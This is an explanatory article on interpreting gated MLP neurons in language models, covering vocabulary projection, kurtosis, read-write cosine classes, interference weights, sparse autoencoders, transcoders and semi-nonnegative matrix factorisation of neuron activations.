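# Sparse directions in language-model MLP neurons and what they explain about neuron inputs and outputs

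## How an MLP neuron reads and writes

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nearly all such models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. Each MLP layer consists of thousands of units called neurons. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs, want to know what each neuron does. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes their weights hard to interpret. Some researchers therefore look for simpler directions, which are vectors recovered from a neuron's weights or from recorded activity that each correspond to one recognisable concept. Several methods now do this, using different definitions of "simple". Work published in 2026 has also reopened the question of whether single neurons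 are poor units for interpretation.

### Tokens and the residual stream

A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and every later layer adds something to that vector. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the update within one layer as two additions:

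x_mid = x_pre + (output of the attention heads)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Attention moves information between token positions, while the MLP works on each position separately. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) attribute most of the extraction of features from text to the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in the models they studied. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual vector by an unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Since every layer only adds to the residual stream, the final vector is a sum of separate contributions, and it makes sense to ask what effect any one of them had.

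### One neuron in a gated MLP

Older transformers such as GPT-2 give each neuron one input vector and one output vector. Most recent open models use a gated design, in which each neuron has two input vectors. Dauphin and colleagues introduced the gate in 2017 and Shazeer adapted it to transformers in 2020, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), which lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that now use it. The layer computes

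MLP(x) = W_out(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_in x)

Here x is the residual-stream vector after a normalisation step that rescales it, σ is a fixed nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each neuron owns one row of W_gate, one row of W_in and one column of W_out. These are its gate vector, its in vector and its out vector. (Some papers call the in vector "up" and the out vector "down".) Written neuron by neuron, the same formula becomes

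MLP(x) = Σ aᵢ · outᵢ, where aᵢ = σ(gateᵢ · x) × (inᵢ · x)

The number aᵢ is the neuron's activation. A neuron "reads" by taking the dot product of x with each of its two input vectors, which measures how far x points along each one. It "writes" by adding aᵢ times its out vector to the residual stream. A neuron fires when its activation is far from zero.

A common choice for σ is SiLU, also known as Swish, which *nGPT* (2024), a paper on normalised transformers, defines as SiLU(v) = v · sigmoid(v). The sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes large negative ones to almost nothing. Suppose that a neuron's gate product is 2 and its in product is −1.5. The sigmoid of 2 is about 0.88, so SiLU gives 1.76, and multiplying by −1.5 gives an activation of about −2.64. The neuron therefore adds −2.64 times its out vector, which is to say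 that it subtracts the vector. Other inputs to the same neuron could give any of these results:

| Gate product | In product | SiLU(gate product) | Activation | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.76 | 2.64 | adds the out vector |
| 2 | −1.5 | 1.76 | −2.64 | subtracts the out vector |
| −1 | 1.5 | −0.27 | −0.40 | subtracts it weakly |
| −6 | 1.5 | −0.01 | −0.02 | almost none |

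In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) describe this as a division of labour in which the gate vector controls whether the neuron fires and the in vector determines the sign. This is a good first approximation, but the row with a gate product of −1 is an exception. SiLU dips slightly below zero before it flattens out, so a weakly negative gate product reverses the sign the in vector would have given.

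A negative activation reverses what the neuron promotes. If adding the out vector makes a token more likely, subtracting it makes that token less likely and favours whatever lies in the opposite direction. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) gives an example from OLMo-7B, an open model. The out vector of neuron 10972 in layer 30 points away from the token "when". The neuron's gate opens if the residual stream contains no sign of "when" as the next token. If time-related tokens are present, the in product is negative, so the activation is negative and the neuron promotes "when". If they are absent too, the activation is positive and the neuron suppresses "when" further, so a label such as "the 'when' neuron" would not capture both effects.

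The same paper gives an example of the weakly negative gate. A neuron in layer 31 of the same model has an out vector that points away from "again". On the word "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, the gate product is slightly negative and the in product is positive, so the activation is negative and reinforces "again". Researchers had often treated functions like SiLU as if they output zero for all negative inputs, which would miss this neuron's effect.

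The sign of a neuron's activation is meaningful only relative to the direction of its out vector. Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing both the in vector and the out vector leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, since the two changes cancel. For this reason, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, count each gated neuron as two features, one for each sign of its activation.

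### From vectors to words

Researchers usually interpret an out vector through vocabulary projection. They multiply it by the unembedding matrix, as if it were the final residual stream, and see which tokens get the highest and lowest scores. For example, if an out vector scores +0.5 for "river" and −0.4 for "desert", and the neuron has the activation of −2.64 from the example above, its direct contribution is −1.32 to "river" and about +1.06 to "desert", ignoring the final normalisation. Both ends of the projection matter for a gated neuron because its activation can be positive or negative. Researchers can project the gate and in vectors in the same way to get an idea of which tokens the neuron is sensitive to. Vocabulary kurtosis measures how sharply a projection concentrates on a few extreme tokens.

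The projection covers only the direct route from a neuron to the output. Later layers also read what the neuron wrote, and they may build on it or cancel it. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, trained models with 405 million parameters and examined every neuron. Most neurons acted through neurons in later layers, and the few with a visible effect on the logits were mostly in the last layers. These were small models without gates, so the proportions may well differ in Llama or Gemma. But a readable list of tokens is at best a partial account of what a neuron contributes, especially early in the network.

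### Why one neuron responds to several things

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one coherent concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. No single phrase describes all four, and a projection of the neuron's weights will tend to mix their vocabularies.

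The standard explanation is superposition, which Gurnee and colleagues define as representing n features in fewer than n dimensions. A d-dimensional space can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. A model can assign one of these directions to each feature, though activity along one direction then registers faintly along others. This interference does little harm when features are rare and seldom occur together. For example, Korean and Arabic rarely appear in the same passage, so the two languages can share neurons with little risk of confusion.

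Superposition is probably not the only reason a neuron responds to unrelated contexts. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with one on-or-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only in the first context, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two of the contexts, the model always narrows the choice to two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, even though nothing is in superposition. They had also tried training models with very sparse activations, but the neurons still responded to mixed contexts. They concluded that it was better to leave the model unchanged and decompose its activations afterwards.

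A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. A penalty during training keeps most features at zero on any given input. Bricken and colleagues used SAEs to decompose a layer of 512 neurons and focused on a run with 4,096 features. Other researchers have trained SAEs on the residual stream instead.

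A transcoder is built in much the same way, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and is trained to reproduce the layer's output. Dunefsky and colleagues train it to minimise ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁, where TC(x) is the transcoder's output, z(x) is the list of feature activations and λ sets the weight of the activity penalty relative to accuracy. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it activates, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output. A transcoder is therefore in effect a wider and more sparsely active MLP, and its features can be compared directly with neurons.

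### Three meanings of "sparse"

All of this work is about sparse directions, but the word covers three different properties.

A direction is sparse in tokens if its vocabulary projection is near zero for all but a small set of tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues search near a neuron's weight vector for such directions, which they call vocabulary channels.

A direction is sparse in inputs if it is active on only a small share of text. The penalties in SAEs and transcoders push towards this, since when few features in a dictionary are active at a time, the typical feature is usually inactive.

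A direction is sparse in neurons if it combines only a few of them. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such directions with k-sparse probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept from the activations of at most k neurons. They found many features in early layers that were spread over small groups of polysemantic neurons, and some features in middle layers that a single neuron seemed to represent.

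A direction can have one of the three properties without the others. One of the SAE features in *Towards Monosemanticity* responds to Arabic script, which accounts for 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, so the feature is very sparse in inputs. Yet 27 of the 512 neurons have coefficients of at least 0.1 in its direction, and the neuron whose activity tracks it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Someone who inspected the model neuron by neuron would have missed the feature. Dunefsky and colleagues regard such dense combinations as typical of SAE features and as a practical obstacle, because tracing how an MLP computes one of them means accounting for many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A single neuron, by contrast, is as sparse in neurons as possible but may still fire on citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and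 Korean.

### Two questions for every method

Sparsity of any kind does not guarantee that a direction explains the neuron it came from. It also matters whether the direction predicts when the neuron fires and identifies what the neuron then writes. Bricken and colleagues similarly hold that researchers should be able to interpret both when an SAE feature is active and its downstream effects, and that the two interpretations should agree.

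Explaining when a neuron fires does not explain what it writes. Oh and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment that they also carry out. They keep all of a layer's input vectors and out vectors but shuffle which input vectors go with which out vectors. Any statistic computed from only the input vectors or only the out vectors stays the same, but the layer can now compute something quite different. A method that analyses only gate vectors may therefore describe very well when a neuron fires without explaining its output at all.

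On the input side, a decomposition can find separate directions that explain separate firings of a neuron, such as one for Korean text and another for HTTP requests. On the output side, the neuron has only one vector, which its activation scales as a whole. A polysemantic neuron therefore adds a multiple of the same vector whichever of its concepts activates it. Only the size and sign of that multiple can vary, so any other difference in the layer's output between the two cases must come from other neurons.

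## What a neuron's raw weights show and hide

The most direct way to interpret a neuron is to read its weight vectors without splitting them or training a second network. This takes little compute, since a vocabulary projection is a single matrix multiplication, and several later methods build on it. It works well for some neurons but is uninformative or misleading for others.

### Neurons as keys and values

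Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, studied a model without gates. They call each neuron's input vector a key, k, and its output vector a value, v. The layer compares x with every key and returns a sum of the values, weighted by how well their keys match:

MLP(x) = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

This is almost the formula for a key-value memory, an earlier type of neural network that retrieves stored vectors by similarity. The only difference is that the weights in a key-value memory must add up to one.

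To find out what the keys respond to, the researchers sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each neuron, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most, and graduate students looked for patterns that appeared in at least three of the 25. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, a neuron's examples often shared only their last word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often shared a topic, such as television shows. The average was an early sign that one neuron can respond to several things, though some patterns may overlap because the students could assign more than one to the same example.

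This evidence about keys came from running the model on text, but Geva and colleagues read the values directly from the weights. They projected each value onto the vocabulary and checked whether the top token was the actual next word in the example that activated the neuron most. The two almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10, but agreement rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. When upper-layer neurons fire and what their out vectors promote are therefore linked, although most of these neurons failed this strict test. Neurons with more concentrated projections did better. Among the 100 most concentrated, 46 had a top token that matched the next word in at least one of their 50 strongest examples. One of them, with the top token "part", matched in 92% of its examples, including a sentence that continued "owing in large part".

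Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, then examined what the values promote. If a neuron with activation m adds m · v to the residual stream, the probability of a token w changes as follows:

p(w) ∝ exp(e_w · x) × exp(m e_w · v)

Here e_w is the token's vector in the unembedding matrix. The product e_w · v depends only on the weights, so a neuron's ranking of the vocabulary is the same for every input, except that a negative activation reverses it.

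Annotators looked for concepts shared by at least four of the top 30 tokens of each value. In GPT-2 they matched 37% of the top tokens to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. In the Wikipedia model the figures were 55% and 23%. One GPT-2 value promoted "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers" and "sushi", and another promoted "which", "whose" and "whom". The values had 1.1 concepts on average in GPT-2 and 1.5 in the Wikipedia model. These averages suggest that out vectors are fairly simple, but they count only concepts that annotators recognised among the top tokens, and most of GPT-2's top tokens fitted no concept.

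The same study found that MLP layers work mainly by promoting tokens. Even when a layer in GPT-2 displaced the leading candidate for the next word, the ten most influential neurons barely changed that candidate's score on average, and other tokens overtook it. This finding may not carry over to gated models, whose neurons can have strongly negative activations. Geva and colleagues also used their readings of the neurons to reduce the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half, by increasing the weight of only ten values. Researchers still use the key-value picture, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) returns to it for a comparison with SAEs.

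### Kurtosis and skewness

Annotating one value took 8.5 minutes on average. At that rate, annotating the roughly 37,000 neurons of the smallest GPT-2 would take more than 5,000 hours, so an automatic way to find the readable ones would help. Vocabulary kurtosis is one candidate measure.

Let z be the vocabulary projection of a weight vector, with one score per token, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of those scores. Avrahamy and colleagues use two standard statistics:

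Excess kurtosis: Kurt(z) = E[((z − μ)/σ)⁴] − 3

Skewness: Skew(z) = E[((z − μ)/σ)³]

E is the average over all tokens in the vocabulary. Subtracting 3 gives a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution an excess kurtosis of zero. The fourth power makes a token ten standard deviations from the mean count 10,000 times as much as a token one standard deviation away, so a few extreme tokens can determine the result. The third power preserves the sign, so skewness is positive if the extreme scores are mostly high and negative if they are mostly low.

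Suppose a vocabulary has 10,000 tokens whose scores follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The excess kurtosis and skewness of the scores are then both close to zero. If ten of the tokens score 10 instead, excess kurtosis rises to about 7.7 and skewness to about 0.8. If five of those ten score 10 and the other five score −10, excess kurtosis is about 7.8 but skewness is zero.

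Neither statistic depends on what the tokens mean. Ten words for rivers and ten unrelated words produce the same kurtosis if their scores are the same. Kurtosis therefore measures sparsity in tokens, and showing that it also indicates a single concept requires separate evidence.

### Does high kurtosis indicate a single concept?

Avrahamy and colleagues tested this on neurons that Hong and colleagues had identified in 2025 in two open models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. The vocabulary projection of each of these "concept vectors" centres on one concept, and removing them makes the model worse at producing knowledge about those concepts. The median concept vector had higher kurtosis than 90% of the out vectors of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

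This shows that known single-concept neurons tend to have high kurtosis, but not that neurons with high kurtosis tend to represent a single concept. If the random sample is representative, about 550 of the roughly 11,000 neurons in a layer of OLMo-7B have higher kurtosis than the median concept vector, and the comparison doesn't show how many of those represent one concept.

The result is also less surprising because of how the neurons were chosen. The concept vectors have clear patterns in their vocabulary projections, and a projection with a clear pattern will usually have a few extreme scores. A neuron that represents one concept in some other way would probably not be in the set. The removal experiments provide more independent evidence, because they connect these neurons to the model's behaviour. The comparison covers only out vectors, so it does not test whether each neuron also fires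 for a single reason.

Avrahamy and colleagues also measured kurtosis during the training of OLMo-2-7B on 4 trillion tokens. The median for out vectors was near zero at the start, rose sharply early in training and then levelled off. It was highest in the middle layers, around layers 15 to 20, and in the final layers. High kurtosis therefore comes from training rather than from random initial weights. But training can also produce high kurtosis in directions that don't represent a concept. "Glitch tokens", which a model has seen too rarely in training, can have extremely long vectors, which cause extreme scores. Avrahamy and colleagues' ROTATE method, which searches for directions with high kurtosis, often ended at glitch tokens until they excluded those tokens.

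### Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes

Kurtosis describes one weight vector at a time. Gerstner and Schütze compute the cosine between each pair of a gated neuron's three weight vectors. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The calculation takes less than a minute per model, needs no text, and covers every neuron.

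A neuron adds more of what it detects if its in and out vectors are similar (enrichment), and removes it if they are opposite (depletion). The gate vector may point along the same line as the in and out vectors or impose a separate condition. The sign of the cosine between the gate and out vectors doesn't matter, because reversing both the in and out vectors changes that sign but not the neuron's behaviour.

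The resulting six classes are below. "High" means a cosine with an absolute value of about 0.5 or more. Each class's share includes both the paper's "typical" and "atypical" variants.

| Class | cos(in, out) | Size of cos(gate, out) | What the neuron does when its gate is open | Share of neurons in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | high, positive | high | adds more of a direction it detects | 0.1% |
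| Conditional enrichment | high, positive | low | strengthens what the in vector detects, if the gate's separate condition holds | 34.7% |
| Depletion | high, negative | high | reduces a direction it detects | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | high, negative | low | weakens what the in vector detects, if the gate's separate condition holds | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | low | high | adds or subtracts the gate direction, in proportion to the in product | 6.8% |
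| Orthogonal output | low | low | writes a direction unlike either one it reads | 54.6% |

Suppose a neuron's in and out vectors both represent the word "review", while its gate vector represents the prediction that a verb comes next. This is a conditional enrichment neuron. When the model predicts a verb, the neuron makes "review" more likely if the residual stream already points towards it, and less likely if the stream points away from it.

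Gerstner and Schütze call their cosine threshold of 0.5 permissive, but it is far above chance. Two random vectors in OLMo-7B's 4,096-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. Cosines near 1 were rare, so most neurons do not copy what they detect. They may instead add something related, such as "Dublin" when they detect "Ireland".

The pattern across layers was similar in all 12 models, which included versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. Among neurons in early-middle layers that wrote along a direction they read, conditional enrichment was the most common type. In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of all neurons wrote along a direction they read. This share rose to as much as 50% in layers 7 to 11, and more than 80% of these neurons were conditional enrichment neurons. The median cosine between in and out vectors was positive in the early layers of every model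 and negative in the last ones. Gurnee and colleagues found in 2024 that depletion occurred mostly in earlier layers of GPT-2, which has no gates, so results from older models may not apply to current ones.

Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the earlier neurons add related information to a concept and the later ones remove information that the next prediction does not need. This explanation is consistent with the cosines, but Gerstner and Schütze had not yet tested it by removing the neurons.

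Gerstner and Schütze also found that the gate and in vectors of most neurons were close to perpendicular. Such a neuron can still use both vectors to check for one concept, which they call double checking, because two perpendicular vectors can both resemble a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, yet each has a cosine of about 0.71 with (1, 1). If the gate and in vectors were both (1, 0), the neuron would have a positive activation on about half of the plane. With (1, 0) and (0, 1), this shrinks to the quarter where both coordinates are positive, so the neuron can detect the concept more precisely.

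The gate and in vectors of neuron 4180 in layer 29 of OLMo-7B have a cosine of only −0.03, yet "here" is among the top tokens of both. The neuron promotes "there", and its strongest recorded activation came after the words "here or". Its cosines place it in the orthogonal output class, even though its input and output are clearly related in meaning. The large share of neurons in that class is therefore not evidence that most neurons connect unrelated concepts.

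Cosines also cannot show which concept is involved or whether there is only one. If a neuron's in and out vectors contain the same mixture of concepts, it counts as an enrichment neuron, just as a single-concept neuron would. Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that they chose case-study neurons they expected to be interpretable, all from the last few layers, so their clear accounts may not be typical.

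### Mixtures and functions outside the vocabulary

Projection is linear, so if a weight vector is the sum of several concept directions, its projection is the sum of their projections. Tokens from the strongest concept can fill the top of the token list, while tokens from weaker ones are hard to pick out from the thousands with middling scores.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested whether reading further down the list would recover the weaker concepts. For 20 neurons in Gemma-2-2B, they took successive groups of 50 tokens, starting from the top. A language model described each group, using the tokens and texts that activated the neuron, and then wrote some new texts that matched the description and some that did not. They counted a description as faithful if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others. Only 10% of the descriptions were faithful, compared with about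 17% to 24% of random descriptions in the same layers. The sample is small, and the first few tokens of a high-kurtosis neuron may still be informative, but the result suggests that the raw ranking does not keep a neuron's concepts together in successive blocks of tokens.

The unembedding matrix may be the wrong matrix for translating early-layer weights into tokens. Geva and colleagues suggested this as a reason for the near-zero agreement they found in those layers. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in layer 4 of OLMo-7B that activates on "Ireland". With the unembedding matrix, its gate vector clearly relates to Ireland, but its other two vectors are harder to interpret. When they used the embedding matrix, which converts tokens into vectors at the start of the model, "Ireland" was among the top tokens for all three vectors.

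Other neurons have functions that a list of tokens would not reveal. An "entropy neuron" writes in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. This barely changes the ranking of tokens, but it changes the length of the residual vector. The model rescales that vector before computing the logits, so the neuron makes the probability distribution flatter or sharper. Gerstner and Schütze found two such neurons in OLMo-7B, both in the last layer. Some neurons instead influence which tokens attention heads attend to, or respond to a token's position in the text. Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't capture functions outside the vocabulary either.

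### Interference weights

A strong, readable connection in the weights may still have no useful function. Superposition causes interference between weights as well as between activations, because a model cannot set each token's score independently when its residual stream has far fewer dimensions than its vocabulary has tokens. In the Anthropic study *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) examined the unwanted connections that result. They define interference weights as linear connections between interpretable components, through the residual stream, that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

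Researchers trained a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters and replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features. They then multiplied the model's matrices to obtain about 331 million "virtual weights", which give the direct effect of tokens, positions and features on one another and on the logits. In one example, the model has to complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the logits favours "utions", which would produce "INutions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only make predictions worse.

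The model tolerates this weight because it has little effect. Turner, Wu and Batson estimate the effectiveness of a weight w on a token's logit as

½ w² E[s² p(1 − p)]

where s is the activity of the source, p is the probability the model gives to the token and E is an average over text. If p is close to zero whenever the source is active, even a large w has little effect. Other parts of the model had already made "utions" very unlikely after "IN", so this weight was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token. The researchers also measured helpfulness, which is how much the model's average loss rises when they remove a weight.

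Large output weights were sometimes informative. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights improved predictions. But a feature for word endings in European languages, especially French, had its largest weights on Arabic script. Input weights could also mislead. One feature fired strongly only on newlines, yet its largest positive input weights came from token positions. These mattered little because a second path through attention almost cancelled them. The weight from the newline token was hard to pick out among many weak positive ones.

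Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights across the whole model raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, from about 3.4. Removing the smallest weights first did much worse, so a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. The model was still complex after interference was removed. In a random sample, 48% of the virtual weights had a positive average effect on predictions, which would be well over 100 million weights in a model with 2.9 million original parameters.

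A neuron's vocabulary projection multiplies an out vector by the unembedding matrix, which is the same kind of product that Turner, Wu and Batson studied. Some of the extreme tokens that give a neuron high kurtosis could therefore be interference. Turner, Wu and Batson did not measure the weights of individual neurons, and their model was tiny, so it is unclear how often this happens in larger models. The weights alone cannot show which tokens are interference, because effectiveness depends on which tokens are plausible when the neuron fires. Even for their small model, they needed about 537 million tokens of text to estimate effectiveness.

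## Directions learned from neuron activations

Weights alone do not show which connections matter on real text, so many researchers start from recorded activations instead. They run a model on a sample of text, store the activation of every neuron in a layer at every token, and look for combinations of neurons that recur. Each combination is a direction in a space with one dimension per neuron. If it gives neuron j the weight zⱼ, it writes the following vector to the residual stream:

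f = Σ zⱼ · outⱼ

A direction learned from neuron activations corresponds to a weighted sum of the neurons' out vectors, so researchers can project that sum onto the vocabulary as they would a single out vector. It is often much harder to work out from the weights what makes the combination of neurons active.

### The first sparse dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues set the pattern in 2023 with their SAEs for a one-layer model. If **a** is the list of a layer's 512 neuron activations at one token, the SAE approximates it as

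**a** ≈ b + Σ sᵢ dᵢ

where b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the direction of feature i and sᵢ is how strongly the feature is active. They trained on 8 billion of these lists, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features.

One of the researchers then rated 162 features and neurons for interpretability, without knowing which were which. The researcher saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if one inspects only their strongest examples. The median feature scored 12, and any score above 8 meant that an item was quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the researcher could not form a hypothesis about it.

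A second test measured how well a description of a feature's or neuron's inputs predicts its outputs. A language model read a description of when a feature or neuron fires, then guessed whether that feature or neuron promotes a given token. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing. Replacing the neuron activations with the SAE's reconstruction also preserved 79% of the reduction in loss that the MLP provides.

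These results come from a very small model, and later work has weakened the case against using neurons as units of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing how a model produces an answer. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement.

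### Rare features that draw on many neurons

An SAE feature can be active on few inputs but still draw on many neurons, as the Arabic-script feature described earlier shows. That feature's three largest coefficients are all negative. Bricken and colleagues looked for Arabic script in the 20 examples that activated each neuron most strongly, and found only one such example across all the neurons. Similarly, the neuron most correlated with a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, had a correlation of only 0.18 and also responded to code, HTML and parts of web addresses.

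The input side of such a feature is hard to trace because, unlike a neuron or a transcoder feature, it has no input vector of its own in the residual stream. Researchers can partly work around this by approximating the layer with its gradient at a token where the feature is active. The gradient is the direction in the residual stream along which a small step would increase the feature's activity fastest, and researchers can compare it with the vectors for individual tokens. In one small model, this comparison showed that a feature that seemed to respond only to an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark also responded to a Hindi character. The approximation is good only near inputs that strongly activate the feature, so it doesn't provide one input direction that holds for all text.

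### Factorising activations into groups of neurons

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, instead limit the number of neurons in each direction. They use semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF). It starts from a matrix A with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximates it as a product of two smaller matrices:

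A ≈ ZY, with every entry of Y at least zero

Each column of Z represents a group of neurons and contains each neuron's weight in that group. The corresponding row of Y contains the group's strength at each token. The researcher chooses the number of groups, k.

The method is "semi" nonnegative because Z can contain negative numbers, which suits gated neurons because their activations are often negative. Since the strengths in Y cannot be negative, the reconstruction can add groups but not subtract them. A neuron with a negative weight in a group therefore always contributes negatively when that group is active. A neuron like the "when" neuron in OLMo-7B, which activates positively in one context and negatively in another, would need to belong to at least two groups.

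The fit starts from random numbers and alternates between two updates. With Y fixed, finding the best Z is a least-squares problem with a direct solution:

Z ← AYᵀ(YYᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. With Z fixed, the second update rescales each entry of Y:

Y ← Y ⊙ √( ([ZᵀA]₊ + [ZᵀZ]₋Y) / ([ZᵀA]₋ + [ZᵀZ]₊Y) )

The subscript + keeps the positive entries of a matrix and sets the others to zero. The subscript − does the same for the negative entries and removes their minus signs. The division and square root apply entry by entry. The factor is above 1 if a larger strength would improve the reconstruction and below 1 if a smaller one would. The factor is never negative, so Y stays nonnegative.

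During training, Shafran and colleagues also keep only the largest 1% of the weights in each column of Z, by absolute value, and set the rest to zero. A layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, so each column keeps about 143 weights. In GPT-2, whose layers are smaller, they keep 5%. This forces SNMF directions to be sparse in neurons, but the method doesn't require them to be sparse in tokens or inputs.

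### An example with three neurons

Suppose a layer has three neurons, and a text sample contains the tokens "audit", "striker" and "fee", the last from the phrase "transfer fee". The neurons have these activations, which form the matrix A:

| | "audit" | "striker" | "fee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Neuron 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Two groups, one for finance and one for football, reproduce these numbers exactly. Their neuron weights form Z:

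| | Finance group | Football group |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | −1 |

Their strengths at each token form Y:

| | "audit" | "striker" | "fee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance group | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Football group | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Neuron 2 belongs to both groups, and its activation is 3 on both "audit" and "fee". On "audit", the finance group contributes all of it, while on "fee", the finance group contributes 1 and the football group contributes 2. The activations of neurons 1 and 3 can distinguish the two cases, which neuron 2's activation alone cannot do.

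The finance group writes the direction 2·out₁ + out₂, and the football group writes out₂ − out₃. On "fee", the layer adds the first direction once and the second twice, which gives 2·out₁ + 3·out₂ − 2·out₃. This equals the combined output of the three neurons.

In the same example, suppose Z is already correct, but both groups start with a strength of 1 on "audit". Applying the second update once changes the strengths to 1.58 for finance and 1.00 for football, and applying it again changes them to 2.05 and 0.92. With more repetitions, they approach the correct values of 3 and 0.

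### Do the groups respond to single concepts?

Shafran and colleagues applied SNMF to several layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small, with k between 100 and 400. For their small text sample, they chose 20 concepts and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences about each.

For the first test, GPT-4o-mini described each group from the tokens on which the group was strongest, then wrote five sentences matching the description and five neutral ones. The researchers compared the group's direction with the neuron activations at each token, took the highest cosine similarity in each sentence, and averaged these over each set of five. The group's score is the logarithm of the matching average divided by the neutral average, so a positive score means the matching sentences were closer to the group's direction.

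More than 75% of the groups had positive scores. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average score ranged from 0.48 in the last layer to 2.99 in the first. If the scores use natural logarithms, these averages correspond to ratios of about 1.6 and 20. The groups did about as well as, or better than, features from large public SAEs trained on MLP outputs. They also beat SAEs with the same number of features trained on the same 200 sentences.

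The comparison with the small SAEs is weak evidence about SAEs in general, because these were hard to train on so little data and their features tended to be active too often or not at all. The comparison with the public SAEs is more informative but not entirely fair. Their descriptions came from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features, rather than from the procedure used for SNMF. GPT-4o-mini also wrote both the sentences used to fit SNMF and the test sentences, which may have favoured SNMF over SAEs trained on more general text.

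### Do the groups change what the model writes?

In a second, causal test, Shafran and colleagues gave the model the prompt "I think that" and amplified one direction while it wrote a continuation. They tried seven strengths and both signs, with eight continuations for each combination, or 112 per direction. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly the text expressed the intended concept and how fluent it was, each from 0 to 2. The researchers combined the two ratings with a harmonic mean, which is low if either rating is low, and kept the best-scoring strength and sign for each direction.

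SNMF scored higher than both kinds of SAE in every layer tested. It often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activity on sentences without a concept from the average on sentences with it. SNMF used no labels, while difference-in-means used 72 examples of each kind for every concept.

The effects were weak in absolute terms, though. The average combined score for SNMF in Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in layer 23, out of a maximum of 2. In early layers, the interventions often made the output express the concept but damaged its fluency.

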